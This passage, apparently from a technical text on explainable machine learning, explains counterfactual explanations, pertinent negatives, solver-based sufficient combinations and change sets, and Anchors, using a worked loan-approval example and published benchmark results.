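A counterfactual is actionable if the person could carry out the change. The simplest way to ensure this is to hold fixed the features that nobody can change and limit the range of the others. DiCE supports both restrictions. If A cannot find a guarantor, holding that feature fixed leaves changing both income and record as the only answer, however hard those changes are. Features can also depend on each other. Mothilal and colleagues mention counterfactuals that give someone a higher degree but a lower age, and they filter these out with rules about cause and effect.

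Fixing a feature also hides its influence. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* describes a loan applicant, Alice, who has a job and rents her home. The classifier accepts employed applicants who are male or own property, so it rejects her. Changing either her sex or her ownership of property alone would reverse the decision. If a program fixes sex because Alice can't change it, she learns only that she would be accepted if she owned property. This may be useful advice, but it conceals the discrimination that would give her grounds to contest the decision.

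The grade predictor had the same problem. For both Black students in the published table, the nearest counterfactual raised their exam score and changed their race to white, which exposed the network's dependence on race. Race stayed the same for the three white students, but Wachter and colleagues note that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. An auditor should therefore let the search change features like race, while a program that gives advice should hold them constant.

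Even when a program changes only permitted features, it may produce an input that never occurs. The first search on the grade predictor assigned students a race of 0.3 or −1, although the only possible values were 0 and 1. The researchers then fixed race at each permitted value in turn and kept the result closer to the original input. Explicit rules can also exclude impossible combinations of values, such as a pregnant man.

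Unlikely combinations are harder to rule out because nobody can list them all. The oldest solution is to return the nearest real case in the data that the classifier puts in a different class. This case is realistic but may be far from the original input. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) describes newer methods that learn a compact representation of the data or restrict the search to regions with many known cases. Some of them use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder rebuilds familiar inputs better than strange ones, so its error can be used to penalize unrealistic candidates.

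Domnich (2025), in *Advancing Human-Centric Counterfactual Explanations in Explainable AI*, changes the distance measure. Her diffusion distance treats two points as close if many short steps through the data connect them, so points separated by an empty region count as far apart. She also penalises changes in an unexpected direction, such as lowering income when higher incomes generally favour approval.

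Realistic counterfactuals usually require larger changes to the input. *PAR* (2026) compared methods on three income and credit datasets and found that more plausible counterfactuals were often further from the original. An applicant who wants advice is probably better served by a plausible counterfactual, even if it is further away, because the nearest one is no help if nobody resembles it. A developer looking for an error near the decision boundary may prefer the closer, less plausible input.

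### Absent features as part of the reason

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, explain a classification using two sets of features. Pertinent positives are a minimal set of present features that is enough to produce the class. Pertinent negatives are a minimal set of absent features that would change the class if added. For instance, a handwritten 3 is a 3 partly because the left side of each loop is open. Extra strokes there would make it an 8, so those empty pixels are pertinent negatives.

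The bank approved the application of A's neighbour in row (1,1,0), and the pertinent positives are the steady income and the clean record. There are no pertinent negatives, because the only missing feature is a guarantor, and adding one would not change the decision. B's refusal has no pertinent positives, because the classifier refuses even an application with none of the features, so her income plays no part. It has two alternative pertinent negatives, the missing record and the missing guarantor. A's refusal also has two, the missing guarantor and the missing pair of income and record, which match the two minimal changes found by the counterfactual search.

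A search for pertinent negatives only adds features, so it misses changes that require removing them. In the arthropod example, a bee has a stinger and two more wings than a fly. No addition would make it a fly, so the answer to "why not a fly?" depends entirely on features the bee has. A general counterfactual search could find this answer by removing the stinger and the extra wings.

The optimisation for pertinent negatives resembles the earlier ones. It penalises the number and size of the additions, and uses an autoencoder penalty to keep the result realistic. For pertinent positives, the program checks whether the chosen features produce the class when the rest of the input is blank. This requirement is weaker than the one for a sufficient combination, which must produce the class whatever values the other features take.

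Dhurandhar and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, procurement fraud and brain activity. It suits digits especially well because a black pixel in those images is empty. For other data, someone has to define what counts as absent. A dark pixel in a photo may belong to a black cat, and an applicant's age has no value that means "none".

### Searching text and images

The methods described so far work best on tables, where each column means something to the reader. Text is harder because there are no intermediate values between two words, so a program has to try whole edits. Wachter and colleagues describe an earlier method by Martens and Provost that removes words from a web page until the classifier no longer labels it "adult". The result is easy to check, but the method cannot add words, so it cannot find that a page was labeled "adult" because certain words were missing.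 A later section covers language models, which can write more fluent edits, including edits of inputs they have classified themselves.

*Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes CFNOW, a tool that handles text, images and tables by converting them all into table-like features. CFNOW first looks for any input that the classifier assigns to a different class, then brings that input closer to the original. It therefore has a usable answer early, even if it stops before finding the best one.

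With images, minimising the distance can produce a counterfactual that explains nothing. Changing thousands of pixels by tiny amounts often changes the class, although a person sees no difference between the two pictures. The altered picture is a valid counterfactual and very close to the original, but the viewer learns nothing from it. Security researchers call such pictures adversarial examples, and Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their search is essentially the same computation as the one used to generate them.

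Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, describe two ways around this. One adds a term that pulls the result towards a prototype of the foil class, which is the average of the five nearest examples of that class in the autoencoder's compressed representation. The other, called Revise, searches among the images that a generative model can produce. If G is the generator and z′ is its input, Revise minimises

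loss(f(G(z′)), y′) + λ |G(z′) − x|

The program varies z′ instead of the pixels, so every candidate is an image from the generator. But a small change in z′ can alter many pixels at once, and sometimes the search finds no counterfactual. Delaney and colleagues cite a failure rate of 22 percent on handwritten digits.

In one study, researchers asked people to explain misclassified digits and doodles by editing them, and compared the results with those of several programs. People made meaningful changes that were larger than needed to alter the classification and that brought the drawing closer to a typical member of the other class. At least for images, the smallest change seems to be the wrong target for explanations meant for people.

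Medical scans are a more promising case, because the difference between two images can be useful. Domnich's thesis includes a method that redraws a scan until the classifier's output changes from "abnormal" to "normal". Subtracting the new scan from the original marks the region that had to change. This method outlined kidney tumours much better than attribution maps did and reduced the amount of marking radiologists had to do by hand.

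### What a counterfactual guarantees

Anyone with access to the classifier can check that a counterfactual is valid by running the classifier on it. This is an advantage over explanations that rely on a simplified copy of the classifier, but the check only covers that one input. If A's letter gives £45,000 as a sufficient income, the check doesn't prove that £46,000 would also be enough.

Neither gradient search nor random sampling is guaranteed to find a valid counterfactual or to return the closest one. Returning a real case from the data guarantees validity if the data contain a case from the foil class, but a closer input may exist. Only an exhaustive search or a logical proof can establish that a change is minimal. Ignatiev and colleagues use solvers to prove that no smaller part of a change would alter the decision. These solvers can also guarantee the new decision over a whole region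 of inputs, as the next section explains.

The closest counterfactual is also rarely unique. Ignatiev and colleagues tried to list every counterfactual that changed the fewest possible features, for classifiers that add up the results of many decision trees. For 428 of 3,755 predictions, the program didn't finish within five minutes. For the rest, the median number of equally close counterfactuals was 19, and the maximum was 17,697. When a program returns only one of them, the user doesn't see that others were equally close.

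### How current methods compare

Ignatiev and colleagues compared their solver-based search with three common methods on the same 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets. The predictions came from tree-based classifiers and small neural networks, and the inputs had 27 features on average. One of these methods, Growing Spheres, draws random inputs from wider and wider rings around the original until one has a different class, then undoes unnecessary changes.

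| Method | Valid, trees | Features changed, trees | Valid, networks | Features changed, networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 99.97% | 2.3 | 100% | 2.1 |
| Growing Spheres | 100% | 3.5 | 98.3% | 9.8 |
| Wachter | 92.2% | 20.6 | 89.4% | 20.1 |
| Solver-based search | 100% | 2.0 | 100% | 2.1 |

DiCE took less than half a second on average for both kinds of classifier. The solver took 2.1 seconds for the trees and 0.3 seconds for the networks, which had at most 1,121 adjustable weights. These results don't show that a solver could handle a large modern network.

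Ignatiev and colleagues warn against reading the results as a general ranking. Wachter's method minimises distance, so counting changed features puts it at a disadvantage. The version they tested also aimed for a probability of 1 and started from inputs already in the target class, which may explain some of the unnecessary changes. The DiCE results come from a variant that samples at random instead of using the gradient search described above.

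*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader benchmark of 14 methods on 18 datasets. No method was best at everything. PPCEF and CCHVAE, which use generative models to stay close to the data, almost always produced valid and plausible counterfactuals. CADEX, a gradient method, found counterfactuals closest to the original input, but they were less realistic. DiCE and the prototype-guided CEGP changed the fewest features. CCHVAE took 11.7 seconds on average, while CEGP took 474. A bank that needs realistic advice for thousands of applicants would probably start with CCHVAE, while DiCE would better suit a developer who wants a short list of changes.

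The benchmark also tested methods for finding advice that works for many people at once. One of these, AReS, seeks a single fixed change for the whole population, and on a census dataset it worked for only 17 percent of people. This may be because different people need different changes. With the loan classifier, for example, a clean record would be enough for B to get the loan but not for A.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, partly because papers use the same word for different quantities. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) defines sparsity as the number of changed features, while Furman and colleagues use the fraction. Results for the same method also vary widely. *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports a validity of 33 percent for DiCE, while Ignatiev and colleagues found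 almost 100 percent in their tests. The data and settings differ, and the breast cancer paper was promoting a rival method, so neither figure can be used to predict how DiCE will perform on a new classifier.

The breast cancer results also show that closeness scores can reward counterfactuals that fail to change the decision. DiCE got a slightly better closeness score than the new method, 0.917 against 0.900, because its failed counterfactuals had barely moved from the original. *FlowCF* (2026) avoids this by measuring distance only for valid counterfactuals. This measure can still favour a method that fails on difficult cases, since only the easy ones then count towards its average. A fairer comparison would report validity for all cases and distance only for those that both methods solved.

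## Finding combinations that guarantee the decision

Running the classifier on a counterfactual confirms the decision for that one input, but a guarantee has to cover every input that shares certain features with the original, and there are usually too many to try. If the classifier is small enough, a program can prove the guarantee by analyzing the classifier itself.

### One claim about every input and one about a single input

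Applicant A has no steady income, no clean record and no guarantor. Someone who knew only that he lacks a clean record and a guarantor could already be certain that the classifier would refuse him. Those two values form a sufficient combination, a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. If v is the original input, c is its class and κ(x) is the class of any input x, then a set S of features guarantees the decision when

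for every x: if x_i = v_i for all i in S, then κ(x) = c

A set of feature values S from an input is a sufficient combination if fixing those values guarantees the classifier's decision, whatever values the other features take, and no smaller part of S does the same. Other names for it are abductive explanation (AXp), prime implicant explanation and sufficient reason.

A change set is a minimal set T of features that can alter the decision if they vary while all the others keep their values:

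for some x: x_i = v_i for all i not in T, and κ(x) ≠ c

A has two change sets, {x3} and {x1, x2}, which match the two minimal changes that the counterfactual search found. The words "for some" mean that a change set doesn't specify which new values alter the decision. If a bank's classifier used income in pounds, the change set {income} would only mean that some other income alters the decision. The applicant would still need to know which one, so a program should also report the altered input it found, known as the witness.

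In a sufficient combination, a missing feature counts as a value like any other. B's refusal had no pertinent positives, but the missing record and the missing guarantor together form a sufficient combination for it.

### Removing features one at a time

To find a sufficient combination, the deletion algorithm starts with every feature fixed at its original value, which guarantees the decision. It then frees one feature at a time and uses a solver to check whether any input that matches the remaining fixed values gets a different class. If none does, the feature stays free. Otherwise, the algorithm fixes it again. The table shows the steps for A when the algorithm tests the features in the order x1, x2, x3.

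| Feature tested | Values still fixed | Approved input found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 (income) | x2 = 0, x3 = 0 | none | x1 stays free |
| x2 (record) | x3 = 0 | (1,1,0) | fix x2 again |
| x3 (guarantor) | x2 = 0 | (0,0,1) | fix x3 again |

The result is {x2, x3}, so the bank would tell A that he was refused because he has neither a clean record nor a guarantor. If the algorithm tests the record before the income, it removes the record and has to keep the income, which gives {x1, x3}. Both explanations are true, and only the order of testing determines which one A gets. A sensible order starts with the features that matter least to the reader, since the algorithm is more likely to remove features it tests early. A lender could also test payment records first to keep them out of its letters.

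One pass through the features is enough. If freeing a feature breaks the guarantee, freeing that feature later would also break it, because more features would be free by then. A classifier with n features therefore needs only n solver calls. The resulting combination has no unnecessary features, but it may not be the shortest sufficient one. For an applicant with all three features, (1,1,1), testing the guarantor first gives {x1, x2}, while testing it last gives {x3}.

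A solver is a program that either finds values satisfying a list of conditions or proves that there are none. It can rule out large groups of inputs at once by deduction instead of trying each one. The conditions must describe the classifier exactly. In a neural network with ReLU units, for example, each unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A yes-or-no variable records which of the two cases applies to each unit, and the rest is linear arithmetic. Writing these conditions requires the network's weights, so someone who can only submit inputs and read the decisions cannot use the method.

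The same approach works in reverse for change sets. The program starts with all features free and goes through them one at a time, fixing each one only if some input with a different class would remain. Fixing A's income and record first leaves {x3} free, while fixing the guarantor first leaves {x1, x2} free.

### How the two kinds of explanation determine each other

The change sets of an input determine its sufficient combinations, and vice versa. To guarantee A's refusal, an explanation must fix at least one feature from each of his change sets. If it left a whole change set free, changing those features could alter the decision. His change sets are {x3} and {x1, x2}, so the explanation must fix x3 and either x1 or x2. This gives {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}, the same two results as the deletion algorithm.

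A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them, and it is minimal if no smaller part of it is also a hitting set. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that the sufficient combinations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the change sets, and vice versa. In A's case, the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient combinations {x1, x3} and {x2, x3} are {x3} and {x1, x2}, which are his change sets.

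The proof relies on a result from the 1980s about diagnosing faulty systems. The statements "A's features have these values" and "the classifier does not refuse A" contradict each other. A sufficient combination is a minimal part of A's description that still produces the contradiction. A change set is a minimal part whose removal ends the contradiction. Programmers already had efficient tools for finding both kinds of set in contradictory formulas, and the proof showed that those tools could also be used to explain classifiers.

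A feature that forms a change set on its own must belong to every sufficient combination. B's change sets are {x2} and {x3}, so her only sufficient combination is {x2, x3}. Her income appears in neither kind of explanation, so it is irrelevant to her refusal in this formal sense. A later section covers criticism of Shapley scores that uses the same idea of relevance.

This rule also corrects an example in *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023), where a student's final grade score is the higher of an optional project mark and a weighted average. The average is 30 percent quiz, 60 percent exam and 10 percent homework. A score of at least 7 earns a B, and at least 9 earns an A. One student gets a B with 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project.

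The deletion algorithm keeps the quiz mark, because a 10 there would raise the average to 9.5. It removes the exam and homework marks, because the project secures a B and the average cannot exceed 8.5 with a 5 in the quiz. It keeps the project mark, because a 10 there would earn an A. Changing either the quiz or the project mark alone can change the grade, so every sufficient combination includes both. The two marks are also sufficient together, so the algorithm gives the same answer in every order, although Izza and colleagues say that a different order would give a different result.

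An explanation that requires exactly 5 for the quiz and 8 for the project is still narrow. Izza and colleagues widen each value into a range, checking at each step whether the guarantee still holds. In the grading example, a quiz mark between 0 and 6.6 and a project mark between 7 and 8.8 guarantee a B. The student learns much more about how the system works from these ranges than from the exact marks. Because the method widens one feature at a time, the ranges can also depend on the order in which it takes the features.

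Finding all the change sets can show whether features matter alone or only together. In the 2020 experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues trained an ensemble of decision trees to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. In a real 6, many pixels near the edge of the image were each a change set, so altering any one of them could make the classifier call the image fake. This was apparently because the generator tended to leave a few grey pixels there. Pixels in the middle changed the decision only when altered in pairs. An ordinary attribution map highlighted pixels in both areas but didn't show this difference.

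They also listed every sufficient combination and change set for each case in six datasets, using ensembles with 50 trees per class. This took between a few dozen and several hundred solver calls per case on average. The change sets were usually more numerous than the sufficient combinations but smaller, and many had only one feature. Their smaller size makes them easier to read, although each shows only one of the ways to alter the decision.

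### Naming the foil

By default, a change set can lead to any class other than the fact. This can be a problem, as the earlier linear classifier with classes P, Q and R shows. It assigns the input with features a, b and c to P. Removing a changes the class to R, and removing b changes it to Q, so {a} and {b} are both change sets. But {a} would be a useless answer to "why P rather than Q?"

To fix the foil at Q, the program replaces the condition κ(x) ≠ P with κ(x) = Q. It starts with all features free, then restores the original values one at a time, as long as some input in class Q remains. For this input, the only change set for Q is {b}, and the only one for R is {a}. These features also gave P its lead over each class in the table of score differences.

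The 2020 duality applies only when the change may lead to any other class. For a named foil, the same reasoning gives a weaker guarantee. The minimal hitting sets of the change sets for Q are the minimal sets of features that rule out Q. Here the only such set is {b}, because the classifier never chooses Q when b is present. Guaranteeing P requires both a and b, because without a the classifier may choose R.

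### What must change and what must stay

If the bank told B that it would approve her with a clean record, she might clear her debts, leave her job and apply again. Her features would then be (0,1,0), and the classifier would refuse her. The advice was a valid counterfactual, but it left out the condition that her income must stay the same.

The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis offer one way to make such statements precise. They treat "if B had a clean record, she would get the loan" as true if she gets it in all the closest possible worlds where she has a clean record. For a classifier, the worlds are inputs, and their distance from the original is the number of features that differ. Ignatiev and colleagues (2026) use this idea to define a closest-world counterfactual, which lists every input that gets a different class with the fewest possible changes. For B, these inputs are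 (1,1,0) and (1,0,1), and the explanation simplifies to "a clean record or a guarantor".

For A, the list contains only (0,0,1), because a guarantor is the only single change that gets him the loan. The list leaves out the pair of income and record, although the pair contains no unnecessary change and may be easier for him. The explanation also takes a lot of computation, because the program has to find every closest input, and there may be infinitely many when a neural network has numerical inputs.

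Their alternative, the conjunctive counterfactual, names one set of features that must change and another that must stay. Let G be the features that change, K the features that stay, y the altered input and q the foil. The explanation guarantees that

for every x: if x_i = y_i for all i in G and x_i = v_i for all i in K, then κ(x) = q

For B, one conjunctive counterfactual is "change the record to clean and keep the steady income". The classifier will then approve her whether or not she has a guarantor. Another is "add a guarantor", which requires nothing else to stay the same. For A, getting both a steady income and a clean record is enough for approval.

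A program can compute these explanations with the two methods already described. It first finds a change set and a witness, such as {x2} and (1,1,0) for B, and then finds a sufficient combination for the witness. Freeing the income would allow (0,1,0), which the classifier refuses, so the income must stay fixed. Freeing the guarantor would only add (1,1,1), which the classifier approves, so the guarantor can vary. The sufficient combination for the witness is therefore {x1, x2}. Removing the record, which had to change, leaves the income as the feature that must stay.

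The program doesn't need to test whether it can free the features that changed. If the new decision were guaranteed without one of them, that feature could return to its original value and the decision would still be different. A smaller set of changes would then have been enough, but the change set is already minimal.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on the same 3,755 predictions they used to compare counterfactual methods. The tree ensembles had 50 trees per class, and the networks had two hidden layers with 16 and 8 units.

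| Average result | Tree ensembles | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Features in a sufficient combination for the original input | 9.0 | 19.7 |
| Features that must change | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Features that must stay | 8.2 | 19.3 |
| Share of features free to vary | 58.3% | 22.2% |
| Explanations that cover only one input | 0.2% | 11.8% |

The explanations for the networks are too long for most readers. Someone who learns that changing two features will alter the decision, provided that 19 others stay exactly the same, knows little more than they would from an ordinary counterfactual. In 11.8 percent of cases, every feature had to have one exact value, so the guarantee covered only the witness.

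The network figures include the effect of an extra step. Many witnesses were very close to the decision boundary, where a small change in almost any feature can reverse the decision. The program therefore changed the same features again, to values that moved the witness as far inside the new class as possible. This raised the share of free features from 17.4 to 22.2 percent and nearly halved the number of explanations that covered only one input.

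The 58.3 percent figure for the trees is somewhat inflated, because a feature that the classifier never uses is always free. In one dataset, the trees used only one of 58 features, so 98.3 percent of the features were free even though the one they used was not. Across all datasets, 48.9 percent of the features that the trees used were free.

The guarantee seldom required extra changes, but the method finds a minimal change, which is not always the smallest one. For about 20 percent of the network predictions, DiCE found a counterfactual that changed fewer features. On the dataset with 58 features, DiCE changed an average of 4.2 features for the networks, compared with 6.1 for the solver.

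A developer who already uses DiCE could add a guarantee by computing a sufficient combination for the counterfactual it returns. Ignatiev and colleagues tried this, and the guarantees had about as many free features as those from their own method. However, in 22.6 percent of cases for trees and 9.2 percent for networks, the sufficient combination left out at least one feature that DiCE had changed. DiCE would then have advised the user to change something that the guarantee didn't require. With Wachter's method, which often makes many unnecessary changes, this happened in 99.2 percent of cases for trees and 82.6 percent for networks.

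### Parallel reasons for two classes

Lipton's Difference Condition refers to the histories of both the fact and the foil, whereas a change set gives only the difference and a sufficient combination gives only the reason for the fact. The framework in *Why this and not that?* searches for a reason for the fact P and a reason for the foil Q together, and makes them as similar as possible.

The simplest version compares two actual cases. The answer has three parts: θ, which is true of the first case, θ′, which is true of the second, and χ, which is true of both. Together, θ and χ must guarantee that the first case is P and not Q, while θ′ and χ must guarantee that the second is Q and not P. The program chooses the shortest such answer, and if several are equally short, it chooses one with the longest χ.

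For B and her neighbour in row (1,1,0), θ is the lack of a clean record, θ′ is a clean record, and χ, the part they share, is a steady income and no guarantor. χ is necessary because B would have got the loan with a guarantor, and the neighbour's clean record would not have been enough without a steady income.

When there is only one actual case, the program constructs the second in one of two ways. The paper illustrates both with a bird that a classifier labels a pelican rather than a seagull. In the example, any bird with a pouch under its beak is a pelican. A seagull has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. The bird being classified is large and has a pouch, a white body, webbed feet and no grey wing.

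If the program searches for the smallest change, it answers that the bird would be a seagull if it were small and had no pouch. If it searches for the shortest pair of reasons, it also makes the bird's wing grey, because "no pouch, small and grey-winged" is a shorter description of a seagull than "no pouch, small, white-bodied and web-footed". The second answer suits someone who wants to know what distinguishes the two kinds of bird, but the first is better for an applicant who has to carry out the change. When the foil is "any other class", searching for the smallest change produces a change set with the fewest possible features.

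The framework has been tested in practice only on a small scale, using decision trees for irises, wines and glass. One tree classified an iris as versicolor rather than virginica. The shared reason was a petal length between 2.45 and 4.75 cm, and the difference was a petal width of at most 1.65 cm. No input in these tests had more than seven yes-or-no features, so the results show that the definitions can produce readable answers, but not that they work for larger classifiers.

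### How hard the computation is

The deletion algorithm runs few checks, but each one can be very hard. The difficulty depends mainly on the type of classifier. For some types, the program can find a sufficient combination in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the classifier's size. For others, the task is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems that no known method always solves quickly.

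| Classifier | Finding one sufficient combination |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | polynomial time |
| Naive Bayes | polynomial time |
| Monotonic classifier | polynomial time |
| Decision list | NP-hard |
| Tree ensemble or ReLU network | NP-hard |

The easy types have a shortcut for finding the worst case. In a monotonic classifier, raising a feature can never lower the class. The loan classifier is monotonic because gaining a steady income, a clean record or a guarantor never turns an approval into a refusal. To check whether a refusal is guaranteed, a program can give the applicant every free feature and run the classifier once. A naive Bayes classifier adds up separate evidence from each feature, so the program can choose the worst value for each free feature independently. In a decision tree, it can check whether the fixed values block the path to every leaf with a different class.

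For decision trees, a program can list every change set in polynomial time, as Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*. But there can be exponentially many sufficient combinations. One image of a handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664 of them, and some had few pixels in common. A reader who sees one combination learns little about the rest. Audemard and colleagues therefore suggest reporting which features appear in all the sufficient combinations and which appear in at least one. A program can find both groups quickly without listing the combinations. For A, the missing guarantor is in the first group, while income and record are only in the second.

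Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021) proved in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* that finding a sufficient combination is NP-hard for decision lists, even though they look as simple as trees. A decision list consists of if-then rules that the classifier tries in order until one applies. Any logical puzzle that consists of a list of conditions can be turned into a decision list. Each condition becomes a rule that returns "no" if the input violates it, and a final rule returns "yes". The decision list returns "yes" for some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so checking whether "no" is guaranteed means checking whether the puzzle is unsolvable.

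Tree ensembles and ReLU networks can represent the same puzzles. An ensemble can use one small tree for each condition, with each tree subtracting a point if the input violates its condition, and a network can do the same arithmetic. Finding the shortest explanation can be harder still. Most of the problems in *Why this and not that?* are complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, because solving them requires searching for a short answer and checking each candidate against all inputs.

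These results describe the worst case, and actual classifiers are often easier to explain. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, argues that such problems are hardly ever intractable in practice, noting that modern solvers routinely handle logical formulas with millions of variables. The largest tree ensemble in the 2026 experiments needed only 10,183 variables and 102,611 conditions, and the solver found a sufficient combination in 1.5 seconds on average. For decision lists, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva could usually list every explanation.

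His argument is convincing for trees and lists but much less convincing for neural networks. A small language model with 0.6 billion weights is about half a million times larger than the largest network in the 2026 experiments, although those experiments don't establish the largest network a solver can handle. Izza and colleagues, including Marques-Silva, list poor scalability for some models as a weakness of the formal approach. For now, a developer who needs exact guarantees would do better to choose a tree-based classifier than to hope that a solver can handle a large network.

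### Guarantees that cover impossible inputs

The definition of a sufficient combination covers every combination of feature values, including some that no real case could have, such as a ten-year-old with a doctorate. An explanation may therefore include a feature only because the decision would otherwise change in an impossible case. In the 2026 network experiments, every feature could take any value between 0 and 1, so if a column recorded a yes-or-no answer, the guarantee also had to cover a value of 0.5. Including such inputs can only make a guarantee harder to meet, so explanations tend to be longer.

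The usual reply is to add domain constraints, which are rules that describe the possible inputs. The solver then ignores any input that breaks them. If D(x) means that x satisfies the constraints, the condition for a sufficient combination becomes

for every x: if D(x) and x_i = v_i for all i in S, then κ(x) = c

Suppose the bank in the loan example accepts guarantors only for applicants with a steady income. The rows (0,0,1) and (0,1,1) then cannot occur. A's lack of a steady income is now enough to guarantee his refusal, because without one he can't have a guarantor. His sufficient combinations change from {x1, x3} and {x2, x3} to {x1} and {x2, x3}. His change sets become {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}, since he can't add a guarantor without also gaining a steady income. The classifier is unchanged, but the bank can now truthfully say it refused A because he has no steady income.

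The constraint made one explanation shorter and one change set larger, as constraints generally do. Ruling out inputs makes a decision easier to guarantee, because there are fewer cases to cover, and harder to change, because there are fewer alternatives. Ignoring the constraints would have led A to look for a guarantor whom the bank would not accept.

The guarantee is then only as reliable as the constraints. An expert in the field can write them down, and researchers have also extracted them automatically from data. Extraction is riskier, because a combination that never occurs in the data may be rare rather than impossible. If the bank had merely never seen an applicant with a guarantor but no steady income, the first such applicant would prove A's explanation false. A developer testing for errors may prefer to leave the constraints out, since corrupted data can produce inputs that violate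 them.

Domain constraints also fail to exclude inputs that are possible but extremely unlikely. If dropping a feature from a sufficient combination would let the decision change on even one such input, the feature has to stay. Anchors avoid this by requiring only that the decision almost always stays the same, and a program can estimate how often it does by sampling inputs.

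## Estimating sufficient combinations by sampling

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaces the solver's proof with sampling, for people who can query a classifier but not inspect it. An anchor is an if-then rule, built from the input's own feature values, under which the decision almost always stays the same. In one example, a text classifier labels the sentence "This movie is not bad" positive, and the anchor is the pair of words "not" and "bad". Neither word suggests a good review by itself, but when both are present, the classifier almost always predicts positive.

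### Precision and coverage

To test a rule, the program draws altered inputs that satisfy it and counts how many keep the original decision. The perturbation distribution determines which altered inputs it draws. If z is an altered input, v the original and κ the classifier, a rule r has

precision = Pr(κ(z) = κ(v), given that z satisfies r)

coverage = Pr(z satisfies r)

A rule counts as an anchor if its precision is at least 0.95, the threshold that Ribeiro and colleagues use throughout. The program chooses the anchor with the greatest coverage among those it finds. A sufficient combination, by contrast, allows no exceptions, even among inputs that the program would never draw.

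The table shows every rule for applicant A when the program draws all eight rows of the loan table equally often.

| Rule for A's refusal | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.375 | 1 |
| No steady income | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No clean record | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No guarantor | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| No steady income, no clean record | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| No guarantor, no steady income | 1 | 0.25 |
| No guarantor, no clean record | 1 | 0.25 |
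| All three missing | 1 | 0.125 |

Three rules reach the threshold, and the two with the greatest coverage are A's two sufficient combinations. The program could return either, but for an applicant with all three features it returns the one with greater coverage. A guarantor alone covers half of all inputs, while income and record together cover a quarter, so the program returns the guarantor.

### Comparing rules with few queries

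Unless the program can try every input, it has to estimate a rule's precision from samples. Each sample requires one query to the classifier, and the number of possible rules doubles with every feature. The search therefore starts with the empty rule and adds one condition at a time, using most of its queries on the rules that are hardest to tell apart.

It does this with KL-LUCB, an algorithm for finding the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and a play wins if the altered input keeps the original decision. The algorithm maintains a lower and an upper bound on each rule's precision. At each step, it draws one more input for the rule with the highest estimated precision and one for whichever other rule has the highest upper bound, then updates both rules' bounds. It stops when the second rule's upper bound is no more than 0.1 above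 the first rule's lower bound. The chosen rule's precision is then within 0.1 of the best candidate's with at least 95 percent probability.

The bounds come from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly an assumed probability q fits an observed share p:

KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

After n samples, the algorithm keeps q as a possible value of the rule's precision if n · KL(p, q) is below a limit, where p is the share of samples that kept the decision. In the simplest version, with 95 percent confidence, the limit is log 20, or about 3. If every sample has kept the decision, p is 1 and the divergence is −log q, so establishing a precision above 0.95 takes 59 samples. If p is 0.96, it takes about 2,700, so rules with a precision close to the threshold need many more samples. KL-LUCB uses a somewhat higher limit because it compares many rules at once.

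A search that adds only the best condition at each step can't undo a poor early choice, and it returns the shortest rule it finds, which may not have the greatest coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use a beam search, which keeps the ten best rules at each length. Once it has found an anchor, it discards any rule with lower coverage, since adding conditions can't raise coverage. In the worst case, the search returns a rule that lists the whole input, which always has a precision of 1 but explains nothing.

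This nearly happens to inputs close to the decision boundary. An income classifier gave one man a probability of only 0.57 of earning more than $50,000, and his anchor contained nine of his twelve features. The Alan Turing Institute also notes that the method must first divide numerical features into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds. One of the original anchors predicts a bad loan for credit scores up to 649, but that number may be the edge of a range rather than the score at which the classifier changes its decision.

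### The same classifier with different applicants

For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the features in the rule fixed and copy all the other values from one random row of real data. This keeps the copied values realistic, but it makes the explanation depend on which rows are in the dataset.

Suppose half of the bank's applicants have a guarantor, and only 4 percent combine a steady income with a clean record. The rule "no guarantor" then has a precision of 0.96. The program returns it because adding a second condition would reduce its coverage. The bank would tell A that the classifier refuses people without a guarantor, although it approved his neighbour in row (1,1,0), who has none.

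The classifier is the same as in the first calculation, but the mix of applicants has changed. The error is only 4 percent, but it matters to A because he would become one of the exceptions if he found a steady job and cleared his record. The rule therefore hides one of his two ways to get the loan. A threshold of 0.97 would have restored the second condition, but it would still miss an exception that applied to 2 percent of applicants.

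An anchor therefore needs to come with its estimated precision and a description of the inputs used to estimate it. The short rule may be enough for someone who wants to know how the classifier treats typical applicants, but a person deciding what to change about her own application needs to know about the exceptions.

### What people could predict from anchors

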